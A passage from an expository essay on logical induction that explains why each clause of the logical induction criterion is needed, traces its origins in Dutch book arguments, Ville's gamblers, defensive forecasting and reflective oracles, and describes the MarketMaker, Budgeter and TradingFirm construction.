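| 10 | $5.00 | no longer plausible | $5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | no longer plausible | $50.00 |

The lowest plausible worth of the trader's holdings on any day is −$4.50. From day 10, the sentence is true in every plausible world, and each further purchase adds 50 cents to that worth, which grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. The calculation assumes that the sentences released by day 9 do not already imply "1+1=2" by Boolean logic. If they did, the trader would risk less.

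Exploitation depends on the mistake continuing forever. If the price rises to $1 on day 1,000 and stays there, this trader's worth stops growing at $499.50, so the trader does not exploit the market. A reasoner can misprice an elementary truth for years without violating the criterion if she eventually corrects the price.

The profit here comes from a sentence that is eventually proved, but a trader can also profit from sentences that never are. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with two sentences, φ and ψ, where arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but never proves either one alone. For instance, φ could state that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and ψ that it is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of φ, and a proof of ψ would be a proof of something false. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents,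 for a total of $5. Once the process has released "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits the market, even though none of its shares ever pays out.

### Removing continuity

The criterion requires strategies to be continuous. If this requirement is dropped and everything else stays the same, no market meets the criterion.

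The argument uses a sentence about its own price, similar to the self-referring sentences D and G in the impossibility proofs. For any computable market and any day n, there is a sentence χ_n for which arithmetic proves that

χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < 1/2.

χ_n is the claim that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Because a program calculates the prices, a finite calculation either proves or refutes χ_n.

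Now suppose a trader is allowed to buy one share of χ_n if its price p is below 50 cents and to sell one share otherwise. This trader profits at any price. If p is below 50 cents, χ_n is true, so the trader pays p for a share worth a dollar and gains 1 − p, which is more than 50 cents. If p is 50 cents or higher, χ_n is false, so the trader receives p for a worthless share and gains at least 50 cents.

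A trader that gains 50 cents a day exploits the market only if its losses are also bounded. The deductive process may take a long time to settle χ_n, and until it does, the bet loses up to 50 cents in some plausible worlds. If the trader makes a new bet every day while the proofs take longer and longer, its open bets accumulate and its worst plausible worth falls without bound.

The remedy is to keep only one bet open at a time, a device Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proof sketches. On day n the trader's program spends n steps running the deductive process and checking whether the sentences released so far settle the previous bet. The trader makes a new bet only if the previous one is settled. The program may detect a proof long after its release, but it always does so eventually, so the trader makes infinitely many bets. After k settled bets, with one more open, the trader's holdings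 are worth at least (k − 1)/2 dollars in every plausible world. Their worth never falls below −$0.50 and grows without limit.

The argument assumes that the market is computable, which the definition of a market already requires. It also assumes that the deductive process eventually settles whatever is provable in a consistent theory that can describe computations, as Peano arithmetic can. No single trader defeats every market, since χ_n has to contain the program of the market it refers to. But each market has some trader that defeats it, and one is enough for the market to fail.

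A continuous trader cannot do this. It could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between, but it would not trade at exactly 50 cents. More generally, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price between them. If it buys at every price, the reasoner can set the price at a dollar, and if it sells at every price, she can set it at zero. Either way, the trader makes no profit in any world. Extending this result to many sentences at once requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the algorithm in *Logical Induction* relies on. Garrabrant and colleagues write that they required continuity "for precisely this purpose".

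The reasoner still cannot charge exactly 50 cents every day. Every χ_n would then be false, and a trader that sold one share each day, whatever the price, would gain 50 cents on each bet. (This trader is allowed because a constant order is continuous.) A logical inductor's price for χ_n must therefore be below 50 cents on some days and at or above it on others, with no pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n converges to 50 cents, and likewise for any other threshold. With a threshold of 80 cents, the prices converge to 80 cents, and the proportion of the sentences that turn out true keeps returning close to 80%.

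"Logical Induction" compares this to someone whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, she will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If she becomes confident in the claim, she makes it false, and if she becomes confident that it is false, she makes it true. So her probability should end up so close to 80% that she can't predict whether the scanner will show it below 80%.

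The first reason Garrabrant and colleagues give for requiring continuity is that prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices. They also interpret it as a principle about reasoning: a trader sees prices only to finite precision, so very small differences don't affect what it does. This makes some sense, because any computable price for χ_n is wrong by at least 50 cents, so a standard that penalised reasoners for mispricing it would penalise all of them and would not separate good reasoners from bad ones. But the interpretation seems to be an afterthought, since no one who set out to describe good reasoning would have begun by asking for bettors who see prices imprecisely.

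A rule that strategies may use only the prices of earlier days would also break the circle, by preventing a trader from reacting to the price of χ_n. But it would exclude traders that buy only when today's price is low, and many of the proofs rely on these. Requiring continuity excludes far less. In their proof sketches, Garrabrant and colleagues often describe a trader that acts abruptly at some threshold, and the full proofs replace it with one that changes its orders gradually over a narrow range of prices. The replacement fails to make money only where the truth of a sentence depends on which side of the threshold the price falls, as it does for χ_n.

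### Removing the limit on computing time

A trader with enough computing time can exploit a market even if the trader's orders must be continuous. A market is computable, so some program calculates P_n(χ_n). If traders have unlimited running time, a trader can run that program first and use the price to choose between "buy one share" and "sell one share". Both orders are constants, and therefore continuous. The trader gains at least 50 cents on each bet, as before, and bounds its losses by waiting for each bet to settle before making the next.

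So under the same assumptions, each computable market has a computable trader that exploits it. If the criterion required a market to resist all computable traders, no computable market would meet it. Allowing uncomputable markets would remove the contradiction but give up the first desideratum.

The argument also shows that an actual logical inductor over a theory like Peano arithmetic must take more than polynomial time to compute its prices. If a program could calculate P_n(χ_n) in polynomial time, an efficiently computable trader could run that program and make the same constant bets. The price of χ_n can move unpredictably around 50 cents only because the inductor is slower than every trader it is protected against.

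The limit on computing time, unlike continuity, also expresses a view about good reasoning. Savage's 10% for a distant digit of pi makes no sense for a trader with unlimited computing time, which can calculate the digit. As in the generalised Benford test, the limit allows a fixed sequence to count as unpredictable. The reasoner must find every profitable pattern that a polynomial-time program could find, but the standard is quite undemanding in one respect, since she may take far longer than the program to find it.

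### Removing the bounds on losses and gains

To exploit a market, a trader must have bounded losses and unbounded gains. If the definition did not require bounded losses, a trader would exploit a market whenever the trader's plausible worth had no upper bound.

Take a sentence φ that the theory neither proves nor refutes. On every day there are plausible worlds in which φ is true and others in which it is false. Let p_i be its price on day i, and consider two traders, one of which buys a share every day while the other sells one. After n days the most favourable worlds judge their worth to be

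(1 − p_1) + ... + (1 − p_n) for the buyer, and

p_1 + ... + p_n for the seller.

These amounts add up to n, so they cannot both stay below a fixed limit as n grows. Whatever the prices were, at least one of the two traders would count as exploiting the market, so no market would qualify, even if neither trader had discovered anything about φ. The only assumption is that the theory leaves some sentence undecided, which Gödel proved for every consistent theory that has computable axioms and contains enough arithmetic.

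The actual definition sensibly allows a reasoner to remain undecided about φ. If φ costs 50 cents forever, the buyer loses 50 cents a day in worlds where φ is false, and the seller loses as much in worlds where φ is true. Neither trader's losses are bounded, so neither exploits the market.

Suppose instead that any guaranteed profit counted as exploitation, even a bounded one. For every theorem φ, there is a trader that buys one share of φ on day 1 and never trades again. Its program contains φ, so the length of the proof doesn't matter. If φ costs less than a dollar on day 1, this trader eventually makes a sure profit. The first day's list would therefore have to price every theorem at a dollar and, by the same reasoning, every refutable sentence at zero. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no program can produce such a list for it, because the list would give a computable way to separate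 the theorems from the refutable sentences, and logicians have proved that none exists.

This version is very close to the classical Dutch book condition, which only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet. The criterion becomes attainable because it allows traders any finite profit, however large. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a weakening of the classical condition, and it is weaker in two ways. It considers only efficient bookies, and it lets each of them win a finite amount. The first change alone would not have been enough, because the trader that buys a single theorem is as efficient as a trader can be.

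### Counting only the sentences that someone proves

A betting shop pays out when an event is settled. One could try to define a trader's worth the same way, by counting only sentences that the deductive process has proved or refuted, instead of valuing the trader's holdings in each plausible world.

If unsettled shares counted for nothing, a trader could sell shares of an undecidable sentence every day, keep the cash and never owe anything. A seller must therefore count each unsettled share as a debt of a dollar, while a buyer must count it as worthless. Under this rule, the trader that bought φ and ψ for $5 is $5 behind forever, because neither φ nor ψ ever pays out on its own, even though "φ or ψ" is a theorem.

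More importantly, some markets that ought to fail would now pass. Take any market that meets the actual criterion, and reset two of its prices so that "Peano arithmetic is consistent" always costs 20 cents and its negation always costs 30 cents. Suppose an efficient trader exploited the altered market under the new rule. Its trades in these two sentences can only have lost it money, so it could drop them and replace the two prices with 0.2 and 0.3 wherever they appear in its formulas. It would then do at least as well against the original market. It would also exploit that market by the actual definition, because the new rule never gives a trader's holdings a higher value than they have in any plausible world. But no efficient trader exploits the original market, so the altered one passes under the new rule.

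In the altered market, the reasoner forever gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1/2. This violates limit coherence, but nobody can profit from her error. The logical induction criterion values a trader's holdings in all plausible worlds, so a trader can profit from a logical relation between two sentences even if neither is ever settled.

### Which clauses could have been different

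The central idea about good reasoning is that nobody with modest resources should be able to make unlimited money from a reasoner's beliefs at limited risk. The bounds on losses and gains express this idea directly, as does the rule that the trader's holdings are valued in every plausible world. The criterion requires continuity so that some market can meet it. The limit on computing time serves both purposes, since the idea of modest resources requires some limit and no computable market could meet the criterion without one.

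Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that some of the details are arbitrary. They are "not wedded" to polynomial time, which they chose because polynomial-time functions have convenient closure properties. For example, a program that runs two polynomial-time programs one after the other still takes polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as a constant multiple of n² steps, would give faster but what they call "dumber" inductors, and a looser limit would do the reverse. The short version of 2017 also says that polynomial time "is not crucial to the definition".

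*Logical Induction* also calls the exact list of permitted operations in a strategy "somewhat arbitrary". No program can list all continuous strategies, so a smaller class had to be chosen. Its members must be continuous, rich enough to detect many kinds of mispricing, and possible for a program to write down compactly in polynomial time. Another class with these features would do. The deductive process can also be chosen freely, and a logical inductor exists for each one. The criterion is therefore better thought of as a template for a family of standards, each with its own class of traders and source of proofs.

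The continuity requirement is harder to change, and it complicates the claim that stating the criterion and finding the algorithm were separate achievements. It appears in neither the seventeen desiderata nor the combined problem from October 2015. If the criterion required only that no trader with modest resources make unlimited money, and let traders react to prices in any way they liked, no market would meet it. Repairing it would have meant asking how a reasoner could set her prices when traders respond to them, which is already the main question in designing the algorithm.

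## The ideas that led to the criterion

The main idea of logical induction came to Scott Garrabrant on a walk to work in February 2016. For about ten months he had been looking for one algorithm that passes the Benford test and has coherent limits. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction* he recalls noticing that a gambler can beat any algorithm that fails either requirement. The gambler starts with finite wealth, sees the algorithm's probabilities each day, and bets only when he wants to. If no such gambler can make infinite returns, the algorithm meets both requirements.

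Garrabrant told Abram Demski and everyone at the MIRI office about the idea. Jessica Taylor first pointed out that they could use continuity, much as researchers do with reflective oracles. The same day, the two of them proved that some market withstands every continuous gambler, and checked that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both requirements. Garrabrant writes, "At this point the meat of logical induction is done."

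This account is one participant's recollection, written down later. Even the month of the discovery seems to come from a reader, who commented that it was "probably February 2016" and got the reply "fixed".

### The two gamblers

Suppose an algorithm keeps assigning 40% probability to claims that a number in the sequence 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1, when about 30.1% of such claims are true. A gambler can sell shares in these claims at 40 cents each. He keeps 40 cents when a claim is false and loses 60 cents when it is true, so he makes 9.9 cents a share on average.

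He also has to survive his losing bets. Say he starts with a dollar, sells a fifth of a share for every dollar he currently has, and waits for each result before betting again. A false claim multiplies his wealth by 1.08 and a true one by 0.88. If 301 of his first 1,000 claims are true, he ends up with

1.08^699 × 0.88^301 ≈ 4.5 million dollars.

He cannot go broke, because no bet costs him more than 12% of what he has. At a price of 30.1 cents, the same stakes would slowly lose him money.

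The gambler's strategy doesn't require the price to stay at 40 cents. An algorithm that fails the Benford test misprices these claims by some fixed margin on infinitely many days. Since the gambler sees the prices and can skip any day, he can bet only on those days. This works as long as the claims on those days are true about as often as the claims on other days.

Garrabrant's first algorithm for the Benford test was not guaranteed to settle on a probability for an undecidable sentence. Suppose that probability is treated as the price of a share in the sentence, and the price swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A gambler who buys a share at 40 cents and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents on every swing, without anyone having to find out whether the sentence is true.

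Prices can also settle at incoherent values, such as 45 cents for a sentence and 45 cents for its negation. The gambler then buys one share of each for a total of 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are together worth a dollar, even if neither ever pays out.

A gambler can use frequencies to profit by selling sentences at 40 cents each when about three in ten turn out to be true, though he loses those three bets. A gambler can also use logic, buying a sentence and its negation for less than a dollar in total, which guarantees a profit. Both gamblers risk a limited amount and gain without limit, so an algorithm that no gambler can exploit in this way has to respect both frequencies and logic.

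### Dutch books and the limited bookie

Judging beliefs by whether someone could win money by betting against them is an old idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1931). Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show.

Frank Ramsey stated both halves of the Dutch book argument. According to *History of the Term Dutch Book*, he wrote that people whose beliefs violate the laws of probability can have a book made against them. On the next page he added that obeying those laws gives such a consistency in the odds "as shall prevent a book being made against you". Bruno de Finetti published a mathematical treatment in 1937.

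Buying a sentence and its negation for 90 cents illustrates the first half. The second half holds because every bet at coherent prices has an expected value of zero, and so does any finite set of such bets. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so no such set exists.

Whether a bettor can be exploited depends on which cases count as possible. De Finetti counted only the logically possible ones, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe. Ian Hacking in 1967, and later Ellery Eells, wanted a weaker condition, in the hope that a reasoner who is hard to exploit would also reason fairly well. Garrabrant and colleagues call this idea "the cornerstone of our framework". They find Hacking's methods unsatisfactory but describe their approach as "quite similar to his in spirit".

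The idea that nobody should in practice be able to run a Dutch book against a good reasoner is an informal version of the criterion. It had been in print for almost fifty years when "Logical Induction" appeared, but without a definition of "in practice".

One answer, close to Hacking's own, is to limit what the bookie knows, but this sets a very low standard for the reasoner. Another is to limit how long the bookie may calculate. The bookie can then exploit patterns the reasoner has missed, provided that someone could have found them quickly. Garrabrant and colleagues say they drew "some inspiration" for this from Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, must play a role in questions about logical uncertainty.

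Computing time matters even when the logic is very simple. In the comments on *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, a blog post, one reader asks whether a fast algorithm can check a finite table of probabilities for Dutch books. Another replies with a proof that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of problems that have none known. The proof uses n conditions such as "p and not q and r", each with three parts. For each condition, a reasoner offers a ticket that costs $1 and pays n + 1 dollars if the condition holds. A bookie who buys all the tickets pays n dollars and gets back at least n + 1 if any condition holds, so he is certain to profit exactly when every combination of truth values satisfies at least one condition. Deciding whether this is the case is as hard as the satisfiability problem, a standard example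 of a problem with no known fast solution. The reasoner could therefore offer these tickets without being able to tell whether they guarantee her a loss, and the bookie might be unable to tell either.

Other defences of probability theory are harder to adapt in this way. Cox's theorem shows that anyone who extends Boolean logic to a numerical scale of plausibility, and accepts a few reasonable-looking requirements, ends up with the laws of probability. A commenter named Corey brought it up in the discussion of the 2016 paper on Aaronson's blog, and noted that it immediately runs into the problem of omniscience. It is much easier to see how to weaken the Dutch book argument, because that argument involves an opponent whose computing time one could reduce, and Cox's theorem does not.

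A rule that forbade only the Dutch books a bookie could find quickly would still not enforce the Benford test, because the gambler who sells claims about 3↑ⁿ3 at 40 cents is not running a Dutch book. Until someone settles those claims, there are plausible worlds in which every claim he has sold is true and he loses money. The rule would therefore let a reasoner price the claims at 40 cents forever. Garrabrant's gambler only has to limit his losses while his winnings grow without bound, and he needs no guarantee of profit on any particular set of bets. This lets a condition about betting cover statistical patterns as well as logical ones.

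Garrabrant and colleagues list Ramsey, de Finetti and several later writers, and call their Dutch book arguments "a key inspiration for our logical induction criterion". A comment on *History of the Development of Logical Induction* is weaker evidence. A reader asked how important Dutch book theorems had been in suggesting that a market could be used, and called this the part of the story that seemed most like a "non sequitur". A reply reads "I predict somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important." This may well be the asker's own guess, since Garrabrant would hardly need to predict what had influenced him.

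### Forecasters who bet and abstain

Garrabrant's idea of a gambler who watches the prices and decides when to bet has a closer source in his own earlier work on combining forecasts than in Dutch book arguments, which do not explain where he got it.

Garrabrant's first blog post on the site Less Wrong, in June 2013, was about how to merge different probabilities for the same event. His first proposal for logical uncertainty was to repeatedly find sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but did not, and shift those probabilities. He and Demski dropped it in 2014, after noticing that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. With hindsight, the shifts look like traders correcting prices, but Garrabrant's account of the proposal does not mention betting.

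Ray Solomonoff published the standard theory of combining forecasts in 1964. It gives each forecaster a weight, predicts with the weighted average, and then increases the weights of those who did well. This works like a market in which each forecaster's weight is its wealth.

Two forecasters have 50 cents each. Anna thinks an event is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 40% likely. A share that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 60 cents, matching the average of their probabilities, and a share that pays a dollar if it doesn't happen costs 40 cents. Each forecaster splits all their money between the two shares in proportion to their beliefs, so Anna spends 40 cents on the event and 10 cents against it, while Ben spends 20 cents on it and 30 cents against it. If the event happens, Anna's shares pay about 67 cents and Ben's about 33 cents. Bayes' theorem gives the same result. If two hypotheses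 start with probability 1/2 each, and the event is 80% likely under one and 40% likely under the other, their probabilities after the event are 2/3 and 1/3.

Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock studied markets of this kind in 2012. If all the participants bet in this way, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, and the market predicts almost as well as its best participant. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their use of prices as beliefs "bears heavy resemblance" to this work and can be seen as extending it to every sentence of a formal language. They name Solomonoff's theory as an influence, saying that their algorithm "draws significant inspiration" from it, but they acknowledge only a resemblance to the market work. It remains unclear whether Garrabrant had the 2012 paper in mind that February.

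A third forecaster, Clara, sees the price before she bets and adopts it as her belief. She spends 60% of her money on shares that cost 60 cents and 40% on shares that cost 40 cents. This gives her equal numbers of both, so she ends the day with the money she started with, and agreeing with the market has the same result as not betting.

Garrabrant noticed something very similar in November 2015, while working on sleeping experts, the method that lets forecasters abstain. In a version of Solomonoff's mixture built on reflective oracles, the hypotheses have access to the overall distribution, so a hypothesis can avoid being judged on a given day by deferring to the average. So three months before the walk to work, he already had forecasters that could see the group's probabilities and choose when to disagree with them. Replacing weights with wealth turns them into gamblers who can see the prices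 and choose when to bet. He does not say he made the step this way, but he does describe sleeping experts as "pretty close to things that are going on in logical induction".

### Reflective oracles

Clara faces a circular problem, since her bet depends on a price that depends on everyone's bets. Benja Fallenstein, Taylor and the computer scientist Paul Christiano had dealt with a similar problem in a 2015 paper on programs that reason about one another.

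A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The program M may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. A program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". An oracle that always gives the same answer to this question is wrong, because always answering "yes" makes the probability 0 and always answering "no" makes it 1.

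Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano let the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. The oracle can then answer "yes" half the time, which makes the program output 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is permitted. This balance must exist because the program's probability of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the chance of a "yes" rises from 0 to 1, so it must pass through 1/2. A fixed-point theorem extends the argument to all programs at once. In the game of matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, and they reach the same kind of balance by each choosing heads half the time.

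The same difficulty arises in a market when a sentence is about the market's own price. To resolve it, Taylor suggested making the gamblers' orders continuous. The oracle randomises its answers while the market gives a definite price, but both rely on a quantity that varies continuously and so must pass through intermediate values.

Garrabrant names reflective oracles, which Taylor had helped to invent, as the model here. Garrabrant had used them himself when thinking about sleeping experts only months earlier, but it was Taylor who saw that they applied to the gamblers.

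### Ville's gambler and defensive forecasting

Two other pieces of work are so similar to the criterion that they look like sources, but neither appears in Garrabrant's account or in the survey of related work in *Logical Induction*.

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville used a gambler to define what makes a sequence of coin tosses random. Richard von Mises had earlier required the proportion of heads to approach 1/2, both in the whole sequence and in any part that a rule could pick out in advance. Ville proved that this was too weak. For any countable list of such rules, he could construct a sequence that met the requirement for every rule on the list, but in which heads never fell behind tails. A gambler who bets a dollar on heads at every toss of this sequence never has a net loss. If the lead of heads keeps growing, however slowly, his winnings grow without limit, even while the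 proportion of heads approaches 1/2.

Ville therefore replaced the selection rules with gamblers. Each starts with finite capital, bets at fair odds and never goes into debt. A property of sequences has probability zero exactly when some such gambler becomes infinitely rich on every sequence that has it.

Garrabrant made almost the same change as Ville. His generalised Benford test resembles von Mises's definition, in that short programs pick out sentences and the test checks how many of them are true. In February 2016 he replaced the programs with gamblers who have finite wealth and seek infinite returns. Ville, however, holds the odds fixed and tests whether the outcomes are random, whereas the logical induction criterion takes the truths of mathematics as given and tests whether the odds are good. Betting strategies like Ville's are standard in the theory of algorithmic randomness, so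 the idea may have reached Garrabrant indirectly. I know of no evidence that it did, and he could easily have found it on his own.

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer came closer still in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). In their setting a forecaster gives a probability p for a single event each round, and a bettor tries to get rich by betting against the forecasts. Before each forecast the bettor announces how many shares he will buy at every possible price, as a continuous function S(p), with negative values for sales. The event then happens (x = 1) or does not (x = 0), and the bettor gains

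S(p) · (x − p).

The forecaster can always prevent the bettor from gaining, by the same argument that shows a market can withstand a continuous trader who trades in a single sentence. She forecasts a price p at which S(p) is zero, or an extreme price if no such p exists. If she chooses a bettor who would get rich from badly calibrated forecasts and defends against him in this way, her forecasts will be well calibrated.

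The continuity argument used in defensive forecasting was in print eleven years before *Logical Induction*. A commenter on an introductory guide to the theory wrote that it would be appropriate to mention defensive forecasting as a "historical precursor". Defensive forecasting did use continuity first, but this does not imply that anyone at MIRI borrowed the idea. According to Garrabrant, Taylor reached it by a different route.

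Defensive forecasting does not by itself solve the problem of logical uncertainty. The forecaster learns the result of each round before the next one begins, while a reasoner may wait centuries for a proof or never get one. The forecaster also prices one event at a time, so she never has to keep the price of a sentence consistent with the prices of its negation and other logically related sentences.

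### What was new

Most of the ideas behind the criterion had been published by 2016. Hacking and Eells had asked for a Dutch book condition that limited reasoners could meet. Ville had described a gambler with finite capital and unlimited winnings. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer had shown that a forecaster can keep a bettor from making money if the bets depend continuously on the forecasts. A mathematician who knew all this work could have formulated the criterion earlier.

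Garrabrant's contribution was to see that a single condition on gamblers would enforce both the Benford test and limit coherence. The philosophers who wanted to weaken the Dutch book argument cared mainly about logical consistency, and the work on betting and randomness dealt with outcomes that somebody eventually observes. Combining the two approaches requires a way to credit a gambler for holdings that may never pay out. The published criterion does this with plausible worlds, but Garrabrant does not say in his account how he valued such holdings that February.

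The two older requirements also strongly influenced the choice. The idea that nobody should be able to exploit a good reasoner is too vague to test, and most of the many ways to make it exact are either too weak or impossible to meet. Garrabrant could recognise a good version because he had two precise requirements to test it against. He and Taylor needed only a day to check that continuous gamblers enforced both, but it had taken him and his colleagues well over a year to formulate the requirements and learn why they were hard to combine.

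One can still object that the betting idea mattered less than this account suggests. Requiring a reasoner to withstand polynomial-time traders seems fair only because an algorithm turned out to be able to do it. On this view, researchers first had to find out what a limited reasoner can achieve, and then added the talk of exploitation as a justification. The order of events counts against this objection, since Garrabrant and Taylor had the gamblers before the market and used them to work out what kind of market to look for.

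But the objection is right about continuity. The condition Garrabrant thought of on his walk did not require it, and no computable market can satisfy the condition without that requirement. Taylor added it, drawing on work on a different problem, to make the prices exist. The algorithm did follow within hours, but by then the two of them had changed the condition so that an algorithm could meet it.

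## How the algorithm is built and how hard that was

Garrabrant and Taylor had a working market within hours of deciding that gamblers must bet continuously. The published version of their algorithm has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices that a given trader cannot profit from. Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose. TradingFirm combines all the efficiently computable traders into one, so that MarketMaker only needs to set prices against that one trader.

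### MarketMaker

Suppose the market sells shares in one sentence and has one trader, which buys 0.7 − p shares when the price is p dollars. The trader buys below 70 cents and sells above 70 cents (a negative purchase is a sale). If the market sets the price at exactly 70 cents, the trader does nothing, so it gains nothing whether or not the sentence is true.

A trader that buys one share at every price never stops trading, but it cannot gain if the market charges it a full dollar.

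Both prices come from the same rule. If the trader orders v(p) shares at price p, the rule changes the price to

max(0, min(1, p + v(p))).

The rule adds the trader's order to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. MarketMaker needs a price that this rule leaves unchanged. For the trader with the 70-cent target, p + (0.7 − p) is 0.7 whatever p is, so the price must be 70 cents. For the constant buyer, p + 1 is always 1 after the cutoff, so the price must be a dollar. A price strictly between 0 and 1 is unchanged only if the trader orders nothing. A price of 1 can also be unchanged when the trader buys, and a price of 0 when it sells, but neither trade can make money. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding prices to numbers of shares is odd, and say only that "it does the trick".

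With many sentences, the rule adjusts all the prices at once, and an order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. A list of k prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Traders' orders vary continuously with prices, so the rule is continuous and a suitable list of prices always exists.

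The theorem does not provide a way to find that list, and repeating the rule may never reach it. For example, when φ is priced at 40 cents and "not not φ" at 60, the strategy that trades one against the other buys 0.2 shares of φ and sells 0.2 of "not not φ". The rule therefore changes the prices to 60 and 40 cents, then back to 40 and 60, and so on forever, even though it would leave any pair of equal prices unchanged.

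The exact solution may also be irrational, but the definition of a market requires rational prices. For example, a trader that buys 1/2 − p² shares at price p stops trading only when p is √(1/2), about 70.71 cents.

MarketMaker therefore uses an approximate solution. On day n it goes through all finite lists of fractional prices one by one until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars, whatever the truth values of the sentences. The search always ends, because the trader's gain varies continuously with the prices and there are fractions arbitrarily close to the exact solution. Against the trader that buys 1/2 − p² shares, a price of 70 cents is good enough up to day 8. At that price the trader gains 0.3 cents if the sentence is true, and the limit on day 8 is about 0.39 cents. A price of 70.7 cents is good enough up to day 14.

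Over all days, the trader's gains come to less than

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar,

so it does not exploit the market.

MarketMaker uses no logic. "Whatever the truth values" includes assignments that make a sentence and its negation both true, so MarketMaker treats sentences as unrelated labels. It also sets a price of zero for every sentence in which the trader has no order, including theorems.

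### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and returns a version of the trader that never falls more than b dollars behind in any plausible world. Say the budget is $5. In some plausible world the trader is already $3 behind, and today's order would cost it another $8 in that world. It has $2 left, so Budgeter cuts the whole order to a quarter of its size. In symbols, it multiplies the order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

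1 / max(1, L_W / M_W),

where L_W is the amount that today's order would lose in W, and M_W is the budget plus the trader's worth in W before today. If the original trader has ever fallen b dollars or more behind in a world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its later orders.

The algorithm shrinks orders that would break the budget, rather than cancelling them, so that orders change continuously with prices. The possible loss depends on today's price, so if the algorithm cancelled orders, a small change in price could make the difference between a full order and none, and Brouwer's theorem would no longer apply. The shrinking formula is also a legal part of a trading strategy, because the permitted operations include 1/max(1, x), and M_W is a fixed positive number by the time the day's trading begins.

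A trader that exploits a market has bounded losses by definition. If the budget b is larger than that bound, Budgeter leaves all the trader's orders unchanged, so the budgeted version exploits the market too.

Budgeter calculates the smallest value by going through the truth assignments that fit the sentences proved so far. The algorithm uses the deductive process only here. Garrabrant and colleagues stress how little information this process supplies. If one numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, the algorithm receives only a stream of statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

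### TradingFirm

MarketMaker can defend against one trader, but the criterion requires a defence against every efficient one. TradingFirm starts by listing them. No program can always recognise which programs run in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program has written out a valid strategy by then, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, that pair makes no trades that day. Every pair therefore acts as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.

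The time limit on traders is essential. No computable market withstands all computable traders, and this construction fails against them because it needs a list of them all. The list would have to include only programs that always finish, and no program can produce a complete list of those.

TradingFirm then adds up the orders of all the traders on the list, each with every possible budget:

F_n = the sum, over all k and b, of 2^(−k−b) × (the day-n order of trader k with a budget of b dollars).

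TradingFirm includes every budget because there is no general way to tell how much a successful trader will lose before it starts to profit. Trader k joins only on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. There are still infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm can calculate a ceiling on what a trader could have lost so far. Budgets above that ceiling don't affect the trader's orders, so TradingFirm can add their weights together and treat them as one budget.

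The combined trader F can never be more than $2 behind in a plausible world. Trader k with budget b contributes a loss of at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and these amounts add up to 2. Now suppose that some efficient trader exploits the market. It appears on the list as trader k, and some budget b is large enough for it. In every plausible world,

worth of F ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (worth of trader k with budget b) − 2.

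The trader's worth has no upper limit, so neither does that of F. If any efficient trader exploits the market, F does as well. (Missing the first few days of trading changes a trader's worth by a limited amount, so it makes no difference.)

The full algorithm runs TradingFirm and MarketMaker in turn. Each day, TradingFirm uses the prices of earlier days to write F's strategy as a function of the current day's prices. MarketMaker then sets those prices so that F gains almost nothing. If an efficient trader exploited the resulting prices, F would exploit them too. But MarketMaker keeps F's total gains below a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits them, and the algorithm is therefore a logical inductor.

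### How the prices learn

The proof shows that no trader wins forever, but an example makes it clearer why the prices improve. Suppose the list begins with a trader that buys 0.7 − p shares and one that buys 0.2 − p shares. Adding up the weights 2^(−k−b) over all budgets gives 1/2 for the 70-cent trader and 1/4 for the 20-cent trader. While neither has come near a budget, their combined order is

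1/2 × (0.7 − p) + 1/4 × (0.2 − p) = 0.4 − 0.75p.

This is zero at p = 0.4/0.75, or about 53.3 cents. The price is a weighted average of the two targets, with the 70-cent trader given twice the weight of the other.

At that price, after weighting, the 70-cent trader buys a twelfth of a share and the 20-cent trader sells a twelfth, so their orders cancel. MarketMaker prevents the combined trader from gaining, but one trader can still gain at another's expense.

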